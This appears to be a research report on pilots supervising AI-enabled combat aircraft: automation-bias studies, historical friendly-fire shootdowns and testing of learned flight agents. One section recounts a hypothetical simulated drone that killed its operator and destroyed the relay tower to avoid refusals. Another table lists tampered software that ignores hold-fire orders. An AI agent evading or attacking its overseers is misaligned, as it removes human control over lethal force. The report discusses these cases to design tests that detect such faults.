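Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide within 7 or 10 seconds whether an aircraft in a partly obscured picture was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

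People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with some background in AI and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge therefore seems to make people more willing to defer to a machine, while a lot seems to make them less willing. But these figures include switches to both right and wrong answers, so they measure how much people relied on the AI, not how well calibrated their trust was. The evidence of calibration was better among people who had done badly during practice. Their decisions about the AI's advice became more accurate as their AI background increased, from about 50% correct to nearly 70%.

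Soldiers might behave differently from the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample of similar age and education. Their statistical model predicted that, when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets would switch to it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

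That is encouraging, but the cadets changed their answers less often in general, after 14% of recommendations compared with the public's 23%. Some of the difference may therefore come from a general reluctance to change answers rather than better judgment of the advice. The cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds without a time limit, they got 77% right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would produce. The model adjusted for practice scores, but the two groups also took the test three years apart.

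Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 44% or 45% of trials. That figure is probably misleading as evidence of a serious problem with disuse, because it seems to include cadets who already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch. The paper describes an analysis of only those trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 trials should have included it. Because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, the AI should have contradicted the cadet in about half of those trials, but the analysis covers 516.

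The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. The public barely responded to that description. Paying attention to testing is sensible in real life, but in this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one.

None of these participants was a fighter pilot, and flying experience may not protect against every kind of bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone than inexperienced ones to omission errors, which are failures to notice a problem because the automation did not raise an alert. The West Point experiment could not test for omission errors. A controlling pilot would make one by overlooking a friendly aircraft near the target because the CCA's software had not marked it.

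### Do explanations and confidence scores help?

An explanation should help a pilot see when the software has reasoned badly. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers judged two software agents by whether each had picked out the relevant aircraft and made a good plan for them. They often found the agents fell short of good controlling, and they adjusted their trust accordingly. This suggests it would be useful for a CCA to display the evidence behind each "hostile" label. A pilot who saw that an aircraft was labelled hostile only because it flew near another suspect aircraft would have good reason to refuse the shot.

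Explanations can also make bad advice more persuasive. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people answer questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Explanations may have been more useful to the controllers because they could check the agents' reasoning against their own expert knowledge. Pilots have expert knowledge too, but they may have only 12 seconds to make that check.

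Confidence scores are quicker to read, and there is good evidence that they can help pilots judge when to trust a system. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly through simulated icing with a system that advised them how to respond. Some pilots knew only the system's overall accuracy, while others saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The pilots who saw its confidence change stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a response that was not working. They were distinguishing good advice from bad, which a CCA pilot would also have to do when jamming began.

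The CAE experiment shows a risk of the same remedy, because a misleading score led people to make worse decisions. A CCA's score could be misleading when it matters most. The software could report 95% confidence in a wrong answer if it had never encountered a particular kind of jamming, or if an enemy had found a way to make a friendly aircraft look hostile. Engineers would need to test the score under jamming and deception, and have the software lower it automatically when the sensors detect conditions outside those tested.

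A high confidence score can also discourage people from checking. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. They also gave its predictions too little weight, mostly because they were too sure of their own judgment. The best policy in that experiment was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. That is reasonable for fact-checking, where the designers could measure how often the confident answers were right, but for missile shots it would remove the pilot from the cases where the software was confident and wrong.

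### Training with the software and with its failures

Joint training has had mixed results so far as a way to build calibrated trust. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) divided 60 university students and staff into three groups of 20. One group read a six-page document about an AI teammate, another practised with it for one round, and the third received only basic instructions. Each person then flew four simulated surveillance missions while the AI controlled a second aircraft.

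The training changed how people used the AI. Those who read the document controlled it more directly, and gave it the riskier job of identifying enemy weapons because its aircraft was tougher. Those who practised with it were more willing to let it choose its own tasks. Yet average scores were almost the same, at 1,287 points for readers, 1,295 for those who practised and 1,275 for the rest. The two trained groups did slightly better on a quiz about what the AI would do, but the difference could have been due to chance.

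The participants in Bowers and colleagues' study were mostly keen video-game players, not pilots, and the AI followed fixed rules that a person could work out. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents, structured practice and free exploration, which is sensible because the document helped people understand the AI's design and practice encouraged them to experiment. The study did not test whether people could spot bad advice, because the AI searched for targets and did not recommend attacks. Seven participants micromanaged the AI so much that they neglected their own aircraft, which could be fatal in a fighter.

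Training that includes failures addresses the problem more directly. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people use an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated control system. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked its later advice more thoroughly. The training reduced complacency but did not remove it, and more checking does not always catch more errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Pilots may therefore become worse at catching the remaining mistakes as CCAs become more reliable.

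A CCA simulator could insert wrong labels into missions, especially under jamming and in crowded airspace. Instructors would have to show pilots many more mistakes than would occur in combat, or training would take far too long. This could teach pilots to distrust the software, so instructors should also tell them the measured error rate for each condition. They could then score pilots on how well they distinguish correct labels from wrong ones, rather than on how much they say they trust the aircraft. Pilots who accepted or rejected every recommendation would score zero.

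*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of 76 studies, which found that most research on people working with autonomous systems takes place in laboratories and has limited relevance to real operations. The CAE experiment shows that a realistic test with military pilots is feasible. The next step would be to run one with the Air Force's own mission autonomy software and compare remedies by how many wrong shots pilots refuse under each.

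### When failures are rare

Sceptics can object that no pilot will see enough mistakes to calibrate their trust. If the software misidentifies one aircraft in 100, a pilot has about a 60% chance of seeing no mistake in 50 engagements. Fifty engagements without a mistake would also be consistent with an error rate of almost 6%. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%, the pilot would need to see about 300 correct identifications in a row.

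This assumes that pilots find out whether each identification was right. Participants in laboratory studies usually do. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024), 130 people worked with a simulated drone swarm at 100 sites and learned after each one whether the threat detector had been correct. In combat, a pilot may never learn what a missile hit 60 kilometres away. A pilot who refuses a shot learns even less, because the aircraft flies on and may never be identified.

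The objection is correct about individual experience in good conditions, but weaker where the software often fails. If the software were 70% accurate under jamming, a pilot would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one mistake in ten engagements. A few simulator sessions could teach pilots that the software is less reliable under jamming, provided the simulated jamming resembles the enemy's and the pilots learn the right answers afterwards.

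To judge how often rare mistakes happen, pilots should rely on records from the whole fleet. One pilot may see 50 identifications, but a squadron could review thousands from exercises, where organisers know what every aircraft was. The squadron could then give its pilots an error rate for each type of target and each condition. Even these rates would do little to help pilots predict mistakes caused by a trick that an enemy had kept secret until a war began.

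### When an update changes the mistakes

Records and experience apply to a particular version of the software, and the Air Force wants to change versions often. During ACE, engineers sometimes revised the flight-control software within a day, according to Breaking Defense (2024). Fast updates can fix a dangerous fault quickly, but a pilot who remembers the fault may continue to distrust the corrected software.

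The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose version A makes ten mistakes in 100 engagements, eight of them under jamming. Pilots learn to check every jammed identification, so they catch those eight and miss the other two. The updated version B makes six mistakes, but four of them are in clear conditions. If pilots still check only the jammed identifications, they miss those four, so mistaken approvals double even though the software is more accurate.

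In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed experimentally that an update that improved an AI's accuracy could make people and the AI perform worse together, if the new version made mistakes where people had learned to trust the old one. They proposed training new versions to avoid introducing new kinds of error, even if this made them somewhat less accurate overall. The Air Force could require its suppliers to do this for target identification, while allowing freer changes to tactics such as how a CCA searches an area.

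It could also separate the two kinds of update. Engineers might revise search patterns overnight but change the identification software only a few times a year, each time giving pilots a list of changes and a simulator session on the new version's known mistakes. In an urgent case, such as a newly discovered enemy deception, commanders could install the fix at once and require pilots to check every label until they had practised with it. These checks would slow approvals for a while, but pilots would have no other sound basis for trusting the new version.

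## What did earlier automated weapons show about human supervision?

Experiments can measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes, but the participants know that nobody will die. For decades, missile crews on land and at sea have had to decide whether to fire when lives were at stake. Their computers track and classify approaching aircraft, and a person normally approves the launch, as a pilot would approve a CCA's shot. When crews have shot down the wrong aircraft, official inquiries have worked out what the computer showed them and what might have stopped them from firing.

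### A Tornado that fitted the description of a missile

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system with a ground radar, missile launchers and a small crew in a control van. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to shoot down ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot units had no assigned role against aircraft. They could, however, defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

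On 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both men aboard. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board of inquiry's findings. As the pilot began to descend, the Tornado's flight path matched the profile of an anti-radiation missile in the Patriot's computer, and the Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. When an electronic interrogation got no reply, the track met every criterion for an attack, and the crew fired.

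A person launched that missile, and the crew followed their rules of engagement. But the symbol only showed them that the computer had classified the target as a missile, not how broad the criteria were. The criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide, while the Army Research Laboratory review *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may start from different moments. The difference matters because the board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, and a crew with a minute could have waited for that. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system,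 and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms.

Several safeguards had also failed before the Tornado came into range:

- The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the interrogation, had a fault. The likeliest cause was a power failure that might not have triggered a warning in the cockpit. Procedures existed for flying with a broken transponder, but the crew had to know that it was broken.
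- The battery could send encrypted interrogations, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler type that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and had no wider picture of the aircraft around them.
- Planners had not taken the reach of the Patriot missiles into account when they wrote the procedures for returning aircraft.

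US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. The British account is more useful to designers of other weapons because transponders will sometimes fail, and the other seven factors determined what happened when this one did.

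### Three stations agree about an F/A-18

Eleven days later, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier over central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and reported it to its command centre, which also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. Each unit's report made the others more confident that the track was a missile. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

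More people considered this shot than the one at the Tornado, but the extra people did not help because their judgments were not independent. Suppose each of two batteries mistakes one friendly jet in 100 for a missile. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about one jet in 10,000. If the same feature of a jet's flight causes both mistakes, both will be wrong about one jet in 100, and the second report will make people more confident without making the identification more accurate. Central Command's summary does not give the cause of the error, so nobody outside the military can tell how closely the two batteries' mistakes were related.

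US Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the invasion, and two of them were friendly aircraft. The other nine were ballistic missiles, none of which did any damage. So the Tornado, a friendly aircraft, was the only target that American crews attacked as an anti-radiation missile in the whole war.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000. Friendly aircraft still made up 18% of the Patriots' targets because real enemies were so rare. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to one and concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

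### What the Army already knew

Hawley reports that operational tests before the war had shown that the Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training did not include warnings about it. The developers assumed that operators would make up for the software's known errors, but nobody tested whether they could. Crews believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

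For 12 years the Army had also trained Patriot officers to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and their skill at tracking everything else in the air had deteriorated, according to an Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Crews practised fixed drills and scored well on them. The Army's board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

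Investigators recommended changes to the equipment and to how people used it. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command wanted every aircraft's transponder checked by interrogation after takeoff, and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The Defense Science Board called for better identification equipment, safe corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control over the Patriot's main actions. Hawley's team asked the Army to rethink what it automated and to develop more expert crews. Hawley insisted that soldiers should decide whether to fire, and that accepting the computer's recommendation without question did not count as deciding.

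The Army revised the software and tried adding a larger command post because it believed two people in a van could no longer manage engagements alone. But when it tested these changes in 2006, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that cause them were "still all-too-frequent". The test unit's training had also gone badly, which made it hard to judge how much the new software had helped. The request to release the software mostly left out the problems with human performance.

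### The Vincennes crew misread correct data

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar, computers and missiles, had produced largely correct data.

The USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, on the Iranian coast, for a half-hour flight to Dubai. For the next 3 minutes and 45 seconds, part of the team in the ship's command centre was still trying to sink the boats (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*). Others mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter preparing to attack. The airliner did not answer repeated radio calls, although it had been transmitting the correct civilian code (ADST, *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655*, 2014).

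Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the downed Iran Air airliner had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), found that it had been climbing at 400 to 475 miles an hour inside the corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares the two accounts. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* cites Pentagon sources who said that sailors had misread the radar data under stress and passed wrong information to the captain, who ordered the launch.

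The remedies for the two kinds of error conflict. The sailors on the Vincennes might have noticed that the aircraft was climbing if they had trusted their system more, whereas the Patriot crews needed to trust theirs less. Telling all operators to be more or less sceptical would prevent one of these accidents at the risk of causing the other. On any display, a measured altitude usually deserves much more trust than a label such as "missile" or "hostile".

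Correct data can also be hard to read during combat. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that after the inquiry, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays that show approaching targets. The Pentagon did not discipline anyone.

### Shootdowns from 2024 to 2026

#### The USS Gettysburg

The best-documented recent case resembles the Patriot shootdowns. On 22 December 2024, after an attack by Yemen's Houthi movement, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile hit its target after both crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

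Automation contributed to the USS Gettysburg's shootdown of a Navy F/A-18, but how much is unclear. The ship's identification equipment and its Link 16 data link, which shares the positions of friendly aircraft, had been failing for weeks. The sailors on duty did not know the identification system was down, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. They also believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. The jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and either software or a sailor then labeled the first one an anti-ship cruise missile. Published accounts do not establish which. The Navy later found the same identification software fault on other ships and spent more than $55 million correcting problems in Aegis.

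Investigators still concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available on the ship. The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the accident to poor joint training, weak backup among the cruiser's crew and a lack of cohesion in the group, but does not mention the faulty equipment. Both these problems and the equipment probably contributed. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the carrier group, so its crew had little chance to learn how its systems worked with the rest of the group's.

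The case is also evidence that a supervisor who can stop an attack offers little protection if they first have to work out what is happening. An aircrew radioed "Stop shooting at us", and word of a possible mistake spread among the carrier group's staff. But the watch officer there gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Gettysburg had fired both missiles within about a minute.

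#### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait early on 2 March 2026, local time, during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) reports that an unnamed US official told the Wall Street Journal that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at them. Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026) reports that Iranian pilots later claimed on state television that their own intrusion had caused the confusion. If the American official is right, a pilot in a cockpit made the mistake. It is not known what information that pilot had received from the jet's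 computer or from ground controllers.

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". It is not clear whether a weapon hit the jet (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) describes the finding as preliminary. Central Command has not explained who or what chose the target, so the case is not yet evidence for or against automation.

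### The dispute over AI targeting in Iran

During the Iran war, a deadly strike on a school in the town of Minab drew attention to the Pentagon's growing use of AI in targeting. The strike and the wider use of AI are established. Some allege that AI selected the school, or that someone approved the attack on a computer's recommendation, but the general warnings to Congress that Oliverio reported do not prove this.

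To settle the question, investigators would have to publish where the target came from, how old the intelligence was, and who checked it. The answer would matter for CCAs mainly if AI did play a part. A building does not move, so planners usually have far longer to check it than a pilot has to check an aircraft. If they still accepted a computer's mistake, giving pilots more time would not be enough to prevent similar errors.

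### What carries over to CCAs

A "hostile" symbol on a pilot's tablet could mislead the pilot just as the missile symbol on the Patriot's screen misled its crew, because both present a conclusion as if it were a measurement. If the Patriot crew had seen the evidence behind the symbol, such as "no transponder reply, descending towards you", they might have remembered that friendly aircraft also descend and that their transponders sometimes break.

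The display should also show whether an aircraft failed to reply to an identification query or the equipment could not send a proper one. The Gettysburg's crew did not know that their identification system was broken, and the Patriot crew lacked some of the codes they needed. A pilot supervising a CCA would be even less likely to notice a fault in the equipment, because it is on a different aircraft.

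In both Patriot cases and on the Gettysburg, the mistake was to classify a crewed aircraft as a missile. These cases also weaken the argument that a CCA can be allowed to shoot down incoming missiles without human approval because the target has no crew and a mistake would rarely kill anyone. The self-defence exception let the Patriot crew fire at the Tornado, although their main job was to stop ballistic missiles. A CCA could use stricter criteria, such as a speed that no crewed aircraft in the area can reach, but it would then fail to engage some slower missiles.

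Several CCAs could also make the same mistake together, as the stations that agreed about the F/A-18 did. If four aircraft run the same identification software, they may agree because they share a fault. Agreement among four CCAs that view a target from different angles, or with different sensors, would give the pilot better evidence. The pilot would need to know which kind of agreement the aircraft had reached.

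Other conditions differ, in ways that could make a CCA pilot's supervision better or worse.

| | Patriot crew in 2003 | Pilot controlling CCAs |
|---|---|---|
| Other work | Watching for missiles from a van | Flying a fighter, perhaps under attack |
| Danger of waiting | The crew believed a missile was about to hit them | Often only an uncrewed aircraft is at risk |
| Ways to gain time | A battery cannot move out of the way | A CCA can turn away |
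| More evidence | One radar, with poor links to other units | Several aircraft that can move for a better view, if their links work |
| Keeping friendly aircraft clear | Planners can route them around a known site | CCAs move, so safe routes would have to move too |

The most important difference between the Patriot and CCAs is probably the danger of waiting. A Patriot crew that hesitated over a real missile could have died, which made firing early seem reasonable. A pilot who hesitates over a CCA's request will often lose only a chance to fire or an uncrewed aircraft. The Air Force can therefore train pilots to refuse when they are unsure, although that is harder to justify when the target threatens a crewed aircraft. Rewarding pilots for answering quickly, as the Patriot's training did with its crews, would waste this advantage.

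The pilot's workload is the strongest reason to expect worse results with uncrewed wingmen. Patriot crews accepted the system's false labels even though they had only one job. On the Vincennes, some of the crew could concentrate on the airliner while others fought the boats, but a pilot flying alone would have to assess a possible target while fighting others.

### People also misidentify targets without automation

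Supporters of automation can answer that people make these mistakes without software. In 1994 two F-15 pilots shot down American Black Hawks over Iraq after flying past to look at them. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a similar mistake on the ground in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was close, and snipers and a machine-gun team reported seeing them. Ramos, who led the platoon, gave permission to fire, and two American soldiers were wounded.

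Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have prevented this. He still wants people to decide whether to kill in close ground combat, but accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or in structured airspace, where there is less clutter. Objects are easier to detect in the sky but can still be misidentified, as when the Patriot easily detected the Tornado in fairly empty air but mistook it for a missile.

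The historical cases cannot show whether people or software do worse. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 flights, but nobody knows how many an unaided crew would have shot down in the same war, or how many enemy missiles it would have let through. The record is also skewed because inquiries usually start after a shootdown. When an operator refuses a mistaken recommendation, the aircraft lands safely and there may be nothing to investigate, so operators' failures are recorded much more often than their successes.

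A fair comparison would run the same encounters with people who have only sensor data, with software alone, and with people who approve or refuse the software's recommendations. The organisers would need to know what every aircraft was. They would include broken transponders, lost data links and a realistic share of friendly and civilian traffic, and have pilots fly a fighter while they decide. They would count both mistaken attacks and missed enemies, since a crew that never fires makes no mistaken attacks.

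If people working alone made fewer mistakes than the software while stopping the same number of enemies, the Air Force should not let the software identify targets. If the software made fewer, the Air Force would still have to check whether adding a pilot's approval reduced mistaken attacks further.

The hardest part would be finding enough mistakes to compare. To be reasonably confident that either group attacks fewer than one friendly aircraft in 20,000, the organisers would need about 60,000 encounters without an error. A computer can replay that many recorded tracks, but pilots cannot sit through them. The organisers would have to give pilots a much higher share of difficult cases than they would meet in war, then weight the results by how often such cases occur in war. Those weights would be estimates, and an enemy could make them wrong by creating more difficult cases.

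## Can testing find dangerous behaviour before the aircraft enter service?

Operational tests before the 2003 war showed that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. Testing can therefore find a dangerous fault in time, even if an army then goes to war without fixing it. A CCA is harder to test than a Patriot battery because it moves and chooses its own manoeuvres. Engineers trained at least some of its software, so testers have no written rules to read for that part. The Air Force also hopes to replace that software every few days.

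### Six causes of misbehaviour

An aircraft misbehaves when it does something that the people responsible for it did not intend and would not have approved, such as firing without consent or requesting permission to attack a friendly jet. This can happen even when every part is working normally. A test that exposes misbehaviour with one cause may miss misbehaviour with another.

| Cause | Example in air combat |
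|---|---|
| Wrong identification | The software matches an allied fighter's radar return to an enemy type of similar size and requests permission to attack it. |
| A badly specified goal | Engineers reward an agent for each enemy aircraft it destroys. It chases a distant fighter and leaves the tanker it was escorting unprotected. |
| Conditions absent from training | An agent learned to use an infrared sensor in dry desert air. Over a tropical sea, it takes the sunlit edge of a cloud for an aircraft. |
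| Enemy deception | An enemy bomber flies so close to an airliner that the radar merges them into one track, and the CCA attacks that track. |
| Harmful interaction between aircraft | One CCA fires at an approved target. Another, following its own sensible plan, crosses the missile's path, and the missile homes on it. |
| Tampered software | An intruder at a supplier alters an update so that the CCA ignores orders to hold fire after it receives a certain radio signal. |

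Causes can combine. The Patriot's computer misidentified the Tornado because people had specified the criteria for a missile too broadly.

Enough ordinary trials should expose bad goals and common identification errors. Conditions absent from training are easier to miss, because the testers may not have thought of them either. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, often approves test plans only with caveats, and its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists too little testing in arctic and tropical environments among the usual reasons. Deception and tampering are even harder to find, because an opponent chooses the one case in which the aircraft fails. A million random trials would miss the altered update unless one happened to include the right radio signal.

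### What learned pilots have done

In August 2020, DARPA staged the final of AlphaDogfight, a contest between eight AI systems flying simulated F-16s. The winning agent, from Heron Systems, turned straight towards its opponent at the start of each fight, fired its gun head-on and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity. It then beat a human F-16 pilot in all five of their fights, and the pilot never fired a shot.

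Air Force and Navy training rules normally forbid pilots from attacking head-on or coming within 500 feet of each other. The limit prevents collisions, but it also makes sense in war, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris. Heron's agent broke no contest rules. It had learned to win simulated fights, and close head-on attacks apparently worked in the simulator.

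The simulation also gave Heron's agent an advantage no pilot has in combat, which was perfect information about both aircraft (Aviation Today, 2020). Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the contest for DARPA, said that the AI might have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact" and that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed" (The Next Web, 2020). Nobody knows whether the head-on attack would have worked in a real jet.

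The organisers noticed this tactic because the agent used it constantly. The agent won 213 fights against other computers and lost 16. If it had done something dangerous in only one fight in 5,000, the organisers would probably never have seen it.

DARPA next put learned agents in a real aircraft, the X-62A. They first flew it over several days in early December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DefenseScoop reported that the program had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and later tried head-on attacks, in which the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

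The closest pass was at four times the training limit and about 20 times the distance by which Heron's agent had sometimes avoided a collision. But safety pilots sat in the cockpit, though they never had to take over, and the X-62A has "safety trips" that disconnect experimental software when the aircraft nears set limits, so the wider margin doesn't show that the agents had learned caution.

The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those 21 flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. An official told the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) that the safety trips let engineers update an agent and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. The trips protect the jet whichever agent is flying, but they only limit how the aircraft flies, so they would not have stopped an agent from choosing the wrong target.

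In April 2026, the X-62A made 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights (Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). The AI agent steered using live data from an infrared sensor that tracked a T-38 training jet. Lockheed Martin, which makes the sensor, said earlier autonomy tests had relied more on simulated targets. A parallel program installed another company's agent and tested rules meant to keep it within limits set by operators.

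By then both types of CCA were flying with mission autonomy, according to Aviation Week's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Prototypes Progress On Autonomy Tests* (2026). AI agents have advanced since 2020, when they had perfect information and could crash without harming anyone. But none of these tests, as officials have described them, required an agent to distinguish enemy aircraft from airliners and friendly fighters.

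### The drone that attacked its operator

A widely repeated story about an AI pilot describes a test that never took place. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator when it was refused permission to attack. After engineers penalised it for that, it destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders.

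Hamilton later said he had misspoken. The scenario was a thought experiment, and the Air Force had never run such a simulation. The story therefore provides no evidence about how often a real agent would behave this way.

It is still a good illustration of a badly specified goal. If an agent loses points each time a request is refused, it can score higher by preventing refusals. Testers could look for milder versions of the same fault by refusing many of an agent's requests and recording what it does next. An agent that began to fly where its radio link was weak would need investigation, even if it had never fired without permission.

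### From simulation to operational trials

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Bad goals and frequent mistakes, across thousands of varied encounters | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Flight computer and real parts connected to a simulator | Software that runs too slowly on the aircraft's processor or misreads real sensors | Real weather, vibration and opponents |
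| Surrogate aircraft | Delays, sensor noise and confusing displays | Faults peculiar to the CCA and its sensors |
| Live CCA flights | Problems with handling, data links, weapon release and teamwork | Encounters too dangerous to stage |
| Operational trials | Whether ordinary crews can carry out realistic missions | Rare mistakes and tricks that an enemy has kept secret |

Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) describe the stages of ground testing for learned software that steers satellites in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*. They insist that the software's actions affect what it encounters next in the test. Traditional tests often play back recorded data. If a CCA turned to get a better view of a target during such a test, the recording would continue as though it had flown straight, and the testers would not find out whether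 the turn had helped.

Hobbs and colleagues also describe a "trust gap", in which people don't test a system much because they don't trust it, and the lack of testing keeps them from trusting it. Surrogate aircraft help close this gap. The Air Force has used the MQ-20 Avenger as a stand-in CCA for more than five years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*. On the X-62A, a safety pilot can take over if an agent performs badly. A CCA has no cockpit for a safety pilot, so engineers want to find as many faults as possible before installing the software on one.

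Some live tests concern only the aircraft. In early 2026, CCAs began carrying inert weapons without releasing them, to check the structure, the aerodynamics and the connection between aircraft and weapon (ASDNews' *CCA Program Progresses Through Deliberate Weapons Integration Testing* (2026)). These checks are essential, but a CCA could pass them all and still mistake an airliner for a bomber. Even flights with live missiles leave out the most important cases, because no test team would put passengers near a target to see whether the software holds fire.

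Operational trials let the people who will use the aircraft test it. In April 2026, the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit finished an exercise at Edwards that tested how to operate and supply a CCA under threat, according to Shephard Media's *Industry makes strides on CCA programme* (2026). Cantwell writes that the unit treats the software like a student pilot, so the software must hold position and avoid other traffic before it attempts tactics.

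This last stage often reveals serious problems. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E could judge the combat effectiveness of 11 weapon systems of various kinds. It found four effective, four partly effective and three ineffective. Some could not complete a main mission, and others were unreliable or did badly against certain threats.

### How many clean trials are enough?

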